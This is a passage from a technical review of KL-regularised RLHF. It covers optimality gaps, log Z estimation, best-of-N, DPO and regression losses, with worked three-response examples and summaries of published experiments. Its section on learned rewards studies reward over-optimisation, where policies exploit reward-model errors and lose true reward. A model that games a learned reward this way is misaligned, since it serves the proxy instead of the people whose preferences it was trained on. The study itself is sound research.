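The later paper on undesirable outputs, by some of the same researchers, keeps the sampling half of the method but does not estimate log Z, so it adds no new measurement of the gap.

### The constancy test

A second approach uses only samples from the trained policy. It relies on the fact that the penalised rewards R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] are all equal at π*. For the imperfect policy they are 0.626, 0.562 and 1.307. Zhang and Zhang turn the size of these differences into an exact gap. They take

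β log E_{y∼π}[exp(R(y)/β)] − E_{y∼π}[R(y)].

Substituting the definition of R into the first expectation gives

Σ_y π(y) · [π_ref(y)/π(y)] · exp(r(y)/β) = Z,

as long as π gives every possible response some probability. The first term is then β log Z and the second is J_β(π), so the difference is the optimality gap. For the imperfect policy this is 0.832 − 0.724 = 0.108, as before.

With a finite group of samples, the first term is the lower bound on β log Z from the previous method, with the trained policy supplying the samples. The average estimate is therefore too small:

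| Responses per group | Average estimate of the gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.070 |
| 8 | About 0.088 |
| Unlimited | 0.108 |

Averaging over more groups of the same size reduces the noise but not this bias. If the penalised rewards vary little relative to β, the gap can be approximated more simply by their variance divided by 2β. The usual sample variance is unbiased even for small groups, but the approximation is inexact and gives 0.086 for the imperfect policy.

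Responses that the policy has almost stopped producing cause a much larger error. Suppose the third response has a probability of 0.001, and the other two share the rest in the same proportions as under π*. Their penalised rewards are then both 0.468, while the third response's is 3.956. The true gap is 0.360, but a group of eight has a 99.2% chance of missing the third response, and the estimated gap is then exactly zero. The average estimate over all groups of eight is about 0.016. Equal penalised rewards in a sample are therefore weak evidence that a policy is optimal, although unequal ones prove that it is not.

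Sampling from a broader policy helps to find the missing responses. Zhang and Zhang prove that if the two expectations are taken under another policy π_beh, the true gap is at most C times the result, where C is the largest value of π(y)/π_beh(y). With the reference as π_beh, the imperfect policy gives a result of 0.036 and C is 4, so the gap is at most 0.146. This bound is useful for three responses, but for a long text C is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios and can be too large for the bound to be useful.

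Zhang and Zhang use the finite-group quantity as a training loss. Their software discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, and rescales the loss by β, response length and group size, so the value it minimises does not estimate the gap. Measuring the gap would need fresh, unfiltered samples and the original scale.

### Plotting reward against divergence

Researchers most often compare methods by training each one several times with different KL penalties, then plotting each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference. The upper edge of a method's points is its frontier, and a higher frontier means more reward at the same KL divergence. This comparison does not require log Z.

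In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. One version of PPO received the classifier's scores directly, so it had no reward-model error. DPO, which learned from comparisons labelled by the classifier, still achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

If two policies have the same divergence and one earns Δ more reward, its J_β is also Δ higher for any β, so the other policy must be at least Δ below the optimum. In the sentiment experiment, the reward was correct and DPO found better policies of the same kind, so neither the reward nor the network explains this part of PPO's gap. The comparison gives only a lower limit on PPO's total gap, because DPO may itself have been well below the optimum and the plot would not show it.

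The best possible frontier consists of the Gibbs policies for all values of β. In the three-response example, the imperfect policy has a divergence of 0.552 nats and a reward of 1.000. The Gibbs policy with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.705 and a reward of 1.059, so the imperfect policy's reward is 0.059 below the frontier. This difference is its optimality gap at β ≈ 0.705 and its smallest gap at any β. At the intended β of 0.5, the gap is 0.108 because the policy is also too close to the reference. Even a policy on the frontier can have a large gap at the β its developer chose.

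### Comparisons with best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It requires no training, so if a PPO policy earns less reward at the same KL divergence, the shortfall comes from optimisation or from the limits of what its network can represent. The drawback of best-of-N is that every answer requires N generations.

There is a simple reason why best-of-N should do well. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, choosing the best of N multiplies the response's probability by

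N·u^(N−1) = N·exp[(N − 1) log u].

The best-of-N policy is exactly the Gibbs policy for a reward of log u and β = 1/(N − 1). For other rewards it is only approximately optimal. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-4 obtains about 91% of the largest reward gain possible at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and best-of-10,000 obtains about 95%. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), Yang and colleagues had already proved that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the KL-constrained objective.

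Soft best-of-n, a variant of best-of-n, comes closer to the target for a chosen β. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its divergence from the Gibbs policy shrinks at a rate of 1/n. The constant in that rate matters in practice because, when β is small, the n responses may include none to which π* assigns high probability.

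*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO with best-of-N and also with the theoretical limit, which makes it more informative than a contest between methods. It covers two tasks:

| Task | Starting model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on summaries | Based on Pythia-1B |
| Answering safely | Zephyr-7B | Based on Zephyr-7B |

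Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, came close to the limit, but PPO and GRPO both fell short of it. The paper reports each algorithm's best run from an extensive search over settings, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

PPO's shortfall combines optimisation error with approximation error, since a billion-parameter network may be unable to represent the policy that best-of-N produces by selection. GRPO also rescales rewards, which gives each prompt a different effective KL penalty. The best trade-off across prompts requires the same β for all of them, so GRPO could fall below the limit even with perfect optimisation.

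Errors in measuring divergence can distort such plots too. The usual formula for best-of-N's divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, is exact only when responses never tie, and is otherwise too high. In the three-response example it gives 0.636 nats for N = 4, while the true divergence is 0.464, so using it would make best-of-N look less efficient than it is. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* instead uses an estimator that Beirami and colleagues proposed.

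The limit is harder to estimate at large divergences. One can approximate a Gibbs policy by reweighting n reference samples by exp(r/β), but the estimated divergence is largest when one sample has all the weight, so it cannot exceed log n, or about 9.2 nats for ten thousand samples.

### Larger models

The largest policy in these measurements is Zephyr-7B, which is far smaller than a frontier model, so the results don't establish how close PPO comes to π* in a frontier-scale run. It might come closer with a larger network and better-tuned software, or end further away because responses are longer and β is smaller.

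To publish the figure, a developer would have to fix r, π_ref and β, report J_β on unseen prompts, and bound log Z for each prompt. Samples from the reference would be of little use if the Gibbs policy were 30 nats away, since its typical responses would be about 10¹³ times rarer under the reference. The trained policy is a better source of samples, but on their own they give only a lower bound on log Z, so the estimated gap may be smaller than the true one. With rewards of 0 and 1, J_β has a simple upper limit of 1. For a learned reward with no known maximum, the upper bound above needs an exact sample from π*, which the trained policy only approximates.

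## Learned rewards and the value of a more accurate solver

The gaps in the previous section concern objectives that are known exactly. In RLHF the reward is itself an estimate, so closing the gap may produce responses that people like less, even though it brings the policy closer to the maximum of the learned objective.

### When a smaller gap lowers the true reward

In the three-response example, suppose that people's true rewards are (0, 1, −1) while the learned rewards remain (0, 1, 2). The reward model is right about the two common responses and overrates the rare one by 3. With β = 0.5:

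| Policy | Gap on the learned objective | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.482 | 0.350 | 0.20 |
| Imperfect (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.108 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Mostly the third response (0.047, 0.123, 0.830) | 0.108 | 1.783 | −0.71 |
| Gibbs policy (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 0 | 1.385 | −0.167 |

Moving from the imperfect policy to the Gibbs policy raises the learned reward by 0.385. It also makes the overrated response more common, which adds 0.95 to the learned reward's error, so the true reward falls by 0.57. A larger β helps only a little. The highest true reward of any Gibbs policy is 0.22, at β ≈ 2.1, and every Gibbs policy with β below about 1.18 is worse than the reference policy.

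This does not contradict additive bounds such as Theorem B.1, which limit the worst case. A bound with a tolerance of 0.108 must hold for every policy within that tolerance, including the one that mostly gives the third response. That policy loses 1.71 in true reward compared with always giving the second response, while the imperfect policy loses 0.60. The imperfect policy's optimisation error happens to offset the reward model's error.

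### The over-optimisation experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation raises a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n sampling. Only one set of PPO runs included a KL penalty.

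The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods (b has nothing to do with β). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the divergence of the peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula cannot hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

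Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

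In an experiment that bears directly on solver accuracy, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL penalties. At a given divergence, the runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score, and so came closer to the optimum of the learned objective, but their gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings.

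The gold score falls for different reasons depending on the type of reward error. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The factor exp(r/β) in the Gibbs policy then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the noise. The true-reward factor raises the average true reward by the variance of the true reward divided by β. A smaller β therefore always gives the exact solution a higher average true reward, although part of the gain in learned reward is noise (half of it, if the two variances are equal).

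If these were the only errors, the true reward would never fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the reference in nats, their upper bound on the gain in true reward is

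σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Divergence and the number of comparisons each limit how much reward a policy can gain. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy that stays within K nats of one that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. With p = 0.01, more optimisation stops raising the limit on the gain at a divergence of about 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. That tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by only 14%.

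In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, and the data for this proxy cannot distinguish the two fits. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

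These results confirm that the number of comparisons limits how much optimisation is useful, even with a nearly exact solver. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N, and also approximated the Gibbs policy by reweighting 8,192 reference samples per prompt. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work. The theory is also less well supported than its fit to the results suggests, because it assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. The experiments, however, tested the proxies on new prompts, where any gain must come from generalising to responses that were not in any comparison.

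The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The divergence at which it starts is less consistent. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference without immediately collapsing, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. Gao and colleagues (2022) had found almost the same peak for two policy sizes, but they used the same objective for both. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable in the 2025 experiments, so the penalty may matter more than the 2022 results suggested.

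### Why an exact KL solution can still fail

As the proof of Theorem B.1 showed, a KL penalty can be too small to offset the reward model's errors on rare responses. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and one half under the trained policy. At β = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.31, but the upper bound on the reward model's average error under the trained policy is 500 times its error on ordinary responses.

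Tang and colleagues derive the same dependence on coverage and note that the KL penalty does not affect it, because the learned and true objectives subtract the same penalty, which cancels when one compares them. They also separate the effect of new responses from that of new prompts. If new responses alone could multiply the reward error by at most 5, and new prompts alone by at most 2, both together could multiply it by at most 10.

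Huang and colleagues show the consequences with four responses to one prompt. The reference gives a safe response half the probability, two rare responses 1/(2n) each, and a fourth response the rest, where n is the number of comparisons. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have 0. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The data then cannot show which of the two is good, and the reward model may pick the wrong one. The exact solutions then earn these true rewards, where the reference earns 0.255:

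| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.483 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.489 |
| 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.315 |

At β = 0.05, the KL solution puts more than 99% of its probability on the wrong rare response. This solution, the Gibbs policy, can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. With a χ² penalty, the multiplier is at most of order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these bounds are about 485 million for KL and about 21 for χ².

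A well-chosen β avoids the KL solution's failure in this example, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt. On that prompt the safe response is only slightly better than the others, and a large β keeps the policy from strongly preferring it. No single β then suits both prompts. With a fixed probability, the KL solution loses at least a constant divided by log n for every β, where n is the number of comparisons, while the χ² guarantee is of order 1/√n. Starting from 10,000 comparisons, halving the KL bound requires raising n to 100 million, while halving the χ² bound requires raising it to 40,000.

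Every policy in the comparison is an exact solution, so this failure is entirely statistical. Known guarantees for KL-regularised methods depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class, whereas the guarantee in Theorem B.1 depends only on how well they cover the comparator. A χ² penalty still requires a suitable β. In the three-response example with the faulty reward, the χ² solution earns the most, 0.43, at β = 0.175, but at β = 0.025 it always gives the overrated response.

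Huang and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model. They compared DPO, whose target is the KL solution, with a version that adds a χ² penalty. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries, and the win rates were:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | With χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
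| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

Longer training made DPO worse at both values of β. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned two extra settings for it at each β. It also doesn't test PPO, which might stop further from the KL solution.

### Early stopping

If the exact solution exploits the reward model's errors, a developer could stop training before reaching it. The results of Gao and colleagues support this, since a KL penalty had no measurable benefit over early stopping. Stopping early also saves computation, and for the idealised mirror-descent solver it is exactly equivalent to raising β.

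Another argument concerns the order in which training changes responses. The gradient for a response's logit is proportional to the response's probability, so ordinary gradient ascent changes common responses first. The reward model also has the most data on these responses. In the three-response example with the faulty reward, gradient ascent from the reference with a step size of 1 first makes the good second response more common. After five steps the true reward is 0.43, about twice the maximum along mirror descent's path. The true reward then falls as probability shifts to the overrated third response, and both methods finish at −0.167.

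The same example shows why relying on this is risky. The two solvers start from the same policy and have the same objective and β, yet stopping them early gives different results. If the reward model had instead been wrong about the common response, with true rewards of (0, −1, 2), gradient ascent stopped after five steps would have lowered the true reward from −0.15 to −0.33, while the exact solution would have reached 0.68.

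With PPO, the path also depends on the learning rate, the batch size, clipping and the critic. None of these appears in J_β, so β alone does not show how strongly a run stopped early was regularised. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for 40% longer about doubles it. They could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

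Choosing when to stop requires some information about the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that uses an upper limit on the angle between the true and learned rewards, treating each as a vector. The rule prevented any decline in true reward in all the test environments, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close. For a language model, nobody knows this angle, so developers compare checkpoints using human or automated judges.

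### Finding the cause of a failure

When a trained model performs poorly, a developer can compare it with another policy, such as best-of-N or an earlier checkpoint. The developer measures J_β for both policies, using the same reward model, reference and β, and has people judge their responses to new prompts. If the other policy has a higher J_β and people prefer it, the solver has missed a better policy. If people prefer it despite a lower J_β, the learned objective ranks the two policies wrongly, and a more accurate solver may produce a worse policy.

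A wrong ranking can come from the reward model or from the penalty. Changing one part of the three-response example at a time separates them:

| Reward | Penalty | Solver | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | KL, β = 0.5 | Exact | −0.167 |
| Learned | KL, β = 0.5 | Stops at the imperfect policy | 0.40 |
| Learned | KL, best β | Exact | 0.22 |
| Learned | χ², best β | Exact | 0.43 |
| True | KL, β = 0.5 | Exact | 0.72 |

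Here the main problem is the reward, so changing the penalty helps only partly. A developer can make all these changes in an experiment with a gold reward model. With real users, the nearest substitute for the last row is to collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses. If the reward model ranks these much less accurately than responses from the reference policy, its training data do not cover the new policy. The developer can then refit the reward model with the new comparisons added, or strengthen the penalty. If accuracy is equally poor on both, the reward model was weak from the start.

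Ranking accuracy can still miss errors in the size of reward differences. In the faulty example, the reward model would rank the first two responses correctly even if it exaggerated the difference between them tenfold, but the exaggeration would change the Gibbs policy. Tang and colleagues note that comparisons don't usually reveal the reward model's squared error, on which their bound depends. Training at several values of β gives some evidence about this error. If people's ratings improve when β rises, the original penalty was too weak for this reward model, though an unconverged run can show the same pattern when a larger β merely keeps it closer to the reference.

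New comparisons also share any bias in the original ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of labellers who choose responses that only appear to match what they want. If labellers prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a reward model that scores it highly will pass every test based on the same labellers' choices.

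## Methods that replace policy gradients with supervised losses

The Gibbs formula links the reward of every response to its probability under the optimal policy. A method can therefore use classification or regression to train a policy until its probabilities satisfy the formula, instead of following an estimated gradient of J_β. This avoids clipping and usually the critic. The fit can still be poor, and it constrains the policy's probabilities only for responses in the training data.

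### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the Gibbs formula solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]).

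Only policy probabilities remain, and a language model can calculate those. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and fits it by maximum likelihood. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), where s(y) = β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)].

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with s in place of the reward. The function s is the policy's implicit reward.

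In the three-response example, the Gibbs policy has implicit rewards of −0.832, 0.168 and 1.168, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus β log Z. The imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has implicit rewards of −0.626, 0.438 and 0.693, which imply that the third response beats the second in 56% of comparisons instead of the correct 73%. With enough comparisons of those two responses, gradient descent on the loss corrects this error without any sampling from the policy.

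DPO still has optimisation error. The loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, and developers stop training after a chosen number of passes. The loss may not even have a minimum. If people compared a pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. (A reward model fitted without regularisation has the same problem, because it can keep widening the difference between the two scores.)

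### Small losses and large gaps

Every policy is the exact Gibbs policy for its own implicit reward. DPO therefore has no separate policy-optimisation step in which to fall short, and all its errors are errors in s. Substituting s into the formula for the optimality gap gives

β·KL(π_θ‖π*) = E_{y∼π_θ}[s(y) − r(y)] + β log Z.

The expectation is over the policy's own responses, whereas the DPO loss is an average over the dataset, so the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million response has a reward of 2, all others have 0, and β = 0.1. With unlimited comparisons of response pairs drawn from π_ref, the untrained reference policy has a loss less than a millionth above the minimum, because almost no pair contains the good response, but its gap on J_β is 0.62.

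*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the DPO loss through π_ref. An example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) shows that the constraint is weak on responses outside the data. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and never produces a third. The only comparison in the data favours the first response over the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) then minimises the DPO loss, even though its KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its J_β is minus infinity.

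Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that exact two-stage training can reach only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. The proof requires the third response to have a reference probability of exactly zero, but a softmax network gives every response a nonzero probability. If that probability were one in a million and β were 0.1, an exact solver would reach essentially one of the policies that the proof excludes if the reward model scored the third response about 1.5 points above the first. Whether two-stage training is safer then depends on how the reward model generalises to responses that nobody compared.

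In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that was absent from the preference comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its sampling these responses and penalising divergence from the reference policy.

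### Regression on the optimality condition

When a reward model or an automatic check can score responses, a method can fit the Gibbs formula to the scores directly. *REBEL* (2024) does this with pairs of responses. Given two responses from the previous policy π_old, it minimises the square of

β log[π_θ(y₁)/π_old(y₁)] − β log[π_θ(y₂)/π_old(y₂)] − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)].

Z cancels here as it does in DPO. If the loss is zero on every possible pair, π_θ is the exact Gibbs policy for reference π_old, which is the result of one mirror-descent step. The method then samples new pairs and repeats. Because the reference changes every round, the reward must include any lasting penalty for moving away from π_ref. *REBEL* also shows that the natural policy gradient is a variant of this regression.

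In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang derives KLPO, a more general method whose pairwise case is *REBEL*. Let μ be the policy that generated the responses. At the optimum, r(y) − β log[π_θ(y)/μ(y)] is the same for every response, but this constant contains log Z. Zhang treats the constant as an unknown intercept and uses the best-fitting value, which is the average of the expression over μ. The loss is the variance of the expression over μ, divided by 2β.

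On fresh samples, with π_θ equal to μ, the gradient of this loss is minus the policy gradient of the regularised objective, so minimising the loss moves the policy in the same direction. The two methods differ only after the policy moves away from μ, because the policy gradient then includes the importance ratio π_θ/μ, which PPO has to clip, and the regression gradient does not. However, the regression needs μ to cover every possible response. For the imperfect policy in the three-response example, the loss is 0.086 on samples from that policy but only 0.024 on samples from the reference, which rarely include the third response.

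The regression also needs a network that can represent the target π*. Maximising J_β minimises KL(π_θ‖π*), while the regression with a fixed intercept minimises the average of log²(π_θ/π*) over μ. If the network cannot represent π*, these can have different solutions, so even a perfect optimiser of the regression loss may not find the policy with the highest J_β that the network can represent.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* (GGPO) turns the earlier test for equal penalised rewards into a loss over whole groups of responses. This loss equals β·KL(π_θ‖π*) when the responses are freshly sampled and the group size is unlimited. However, Zhang and Zhang show that because training holds the sampled responses fixed, the gradient points towards a smaller KL(π*‖π_θ) instead. Both divergences are zero at π*, so the difference matters only when the policy cannot reach π*.

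GGPO takes a softmax over the penalised rewards of a group of m responses, then subtracts 1/m from each response's share to get its weight. Suppose m is 4, rewards are 0 or 1 and β is very small. If one response is correct, it gets a weight of about +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If three are correct, their weights sum to +0.25, so updates are largest when correct responses are rare.

| Method | Data for each prompt | When a small loss implies a nearly optimal policy |
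|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labelled pairs | The pairs cover the responses the trained policy produces |
| *REBEL* | Two scored responses, sampled afresh each round | The pairs cover the responses of the next policy |
| KLPO on whole responses | Several scored responses | The sampler covers all responses and the network can represent the target |
| KLPO on tokens | One scored response | The sampler covers all next tokens and the network can represent the target |
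| GGPO | A group of scored responses | The trained policy makes no response much likelier than the sampler does |

Token-level KLPO needs only one response because it can use the sampler's next-token probabilities to compute averages at each prefix. Its target, a mirror-descent step at each token, generally differs from the Gibbs policy over whole responses.

### Experiments with regression losses

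Zhang lists only mathematical contributions for KLPO. Experiments have compared the other methods with policy gradients, but few isolate the effect of the loss. *REBEL* reports performance similar to or better than PPO and DPO on language and image generation, with less computation than PPO. These are benchmark results, so they do not establish which method reached a higher J_β.

Zhang and Zhang compared GGPO with GRPO and with AGRO, which minimises the variance of penalised rewards, on five sets of mathematics problems and two model sizes. GGPO scored highest when the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differed. It kept its accuracy when the sampler received new weights every 128 updates instead of every 8, whereas GRPO and AGRO became less accurate. Truncated importance ratios helped GRPO at the longest interval, but it remained less accurate than GGPO.

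The loss does not fully explain this advantage, because GGPO also reset its reference regularly. With a fixed reference, GGPO scored about ten points below GRPO in the ablation described earlier. The comparison is cleaner with a fixed pool of responses, because no method could benefit from fresh sampling. In that setting, GGPO had the highest accuracy on one mathematics test at every checkpoint from update 160 onwards.

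*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) is older but makes the closest comparison with PPO. Its method replaces PPO's clipped surrogate with the squared difference between the policy's log-probabilities and those of a target policy. It keeps the critic and estimates advantages in the same way as PPO. The experiments fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to answer questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. With settings that gave the methods similar KL divergences from the starting policy, the squared loss reached a higher reward than PPO.

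Since the divergences were similar, PPO's gap on J_β was at least roughly as large as the difference in reward. But the PPO runs mostly used a public library's default settings and an adaptive KL coefficient, so better tuning might have removed the difference. The squared loss also performed much worse on a fixed dataset, which the paper attributes to the dataset's poor coverage of the trained policy's responses.

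### When two-stage training and DPO agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to a 2026 conference, proves that PPO and DPO have the same exact solutions under certain conditions. The main condition is that the reward models one can fit correspond exactly to the implicit rewards of the policies one can train. PPO's optimality gap matters more to the choice between the two methods when their exact solutions are the same.

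The argument is short. For every policy in the class, the reward class then contains s(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], up to a constant. The reward-model loss at s equals the DPO loss at π, so the best reward model is the implicit reward of the best DPO policy, π_DPO. With that reward, the objective for any policy π is

E_π[s] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π_DPO),

apart from the constant. Its maximum is at π = π_DPO, so an exact solver returns the DPO policy.

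The proof that both methods have the same set of optimal policies does not require a large dataset. With little data, however, many reward models fit the comparisons equally well, and so do many policies, so gradient descent may find a different optimal policy with each method. Any difference between the trained policies must therefore come from which of the equally good fits each method finds, from a mismatch between the model classes, or from inexact optimisation. The reward model's scores for newly sampled responses reflect only what it learned from the comparisons and its own pretraining.

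### When the model classes differ

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the classes are too small. They assumed unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and measured J_β with the true reward:

| Does the class contain the true reward? | Does it contain the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
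| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and the classes match | The two are equal |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either can be better |

To illustrate the second row, suppose the network in the three-response example cannot change the third response's probability from 0.05. Two-stage training learns the rewards correctly, and an exact solver returns the best available policy, (0.261, 0.689, 0.05). With unlimited pairs from the reference, DPO returns about (0.204, 0.746, 0.05). Its loss includes comparisons between the first and third responses, and because DPO cannot raise the third response's implicit reward, it lowers the first response's probability too far. This reduces J_β by about 0.005.

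Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, does not always remove this kind of error. Shi and colleagues prove that it can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward and policy model classes match but are too small.

They also find a statistical difference when both classes are large enough. In their construction, a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model can learn this rule on its own. In a policy, the correct choice of first token also depends on what might follow it, and therefore on many features. With n comparisons, the reward model's estimation error is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these bounds are about 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants.

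The example favours two-stage training because the reward model's estimator exploits sparsity and both methods receive the correct parameters for the second token. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, where the two rates cross, these bounds no longer favour the reward model, although a slower estimator keeps the advantage at any n. The result covers only reward estimation, so PPO's optimality gap would add to the error of two-stage training.

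In experiments with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fitting a reward model required less data than fitting DPO's implicit reward. Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a more stable pairwise regression, much like *REBEL*. Their results on trained policies therefore support parts of the theory but do not measure PPO's error.

### PPO and DPO in early comparisons

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO performed as well as PPO-based methods or better, with almost no tuning. A year later, Xu and colleagues found the opposite after tuning PPO more carefully. On a dialogue dataset, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model, the average scores from a separate reward model were:

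| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO with small batches and no extra features | 0.706 |
| PPO with all extra features | 0.718 |

GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of cases and lost 28%. The comparison with iterative DPO is better evidence about the solver, because both methods trained on their own responses with feedback from a learned reward model. PPO still had more information, since it received the scores and iterative DPO received only the rankings.

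Tuning mattered much more for writing programs. Before reinforcement learning, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark when allowed five attempts at each. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model raised it to 44.4%. Anyone who used the basic version in a comparison would have concluded that PPO damages the model. The moving reference also changes the objective, so the last improvement is not evidence of a smaller gap on the original J_β.

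On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the starting model solved 15.2%. After training with PPO it solved 22.4%, with iterative DPO 3.2%, and with DPO none. The DPO model wrote many meaningless pieces of code. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO ran its own programs against test cases, so the methods differed in their data as well as their algorithms.

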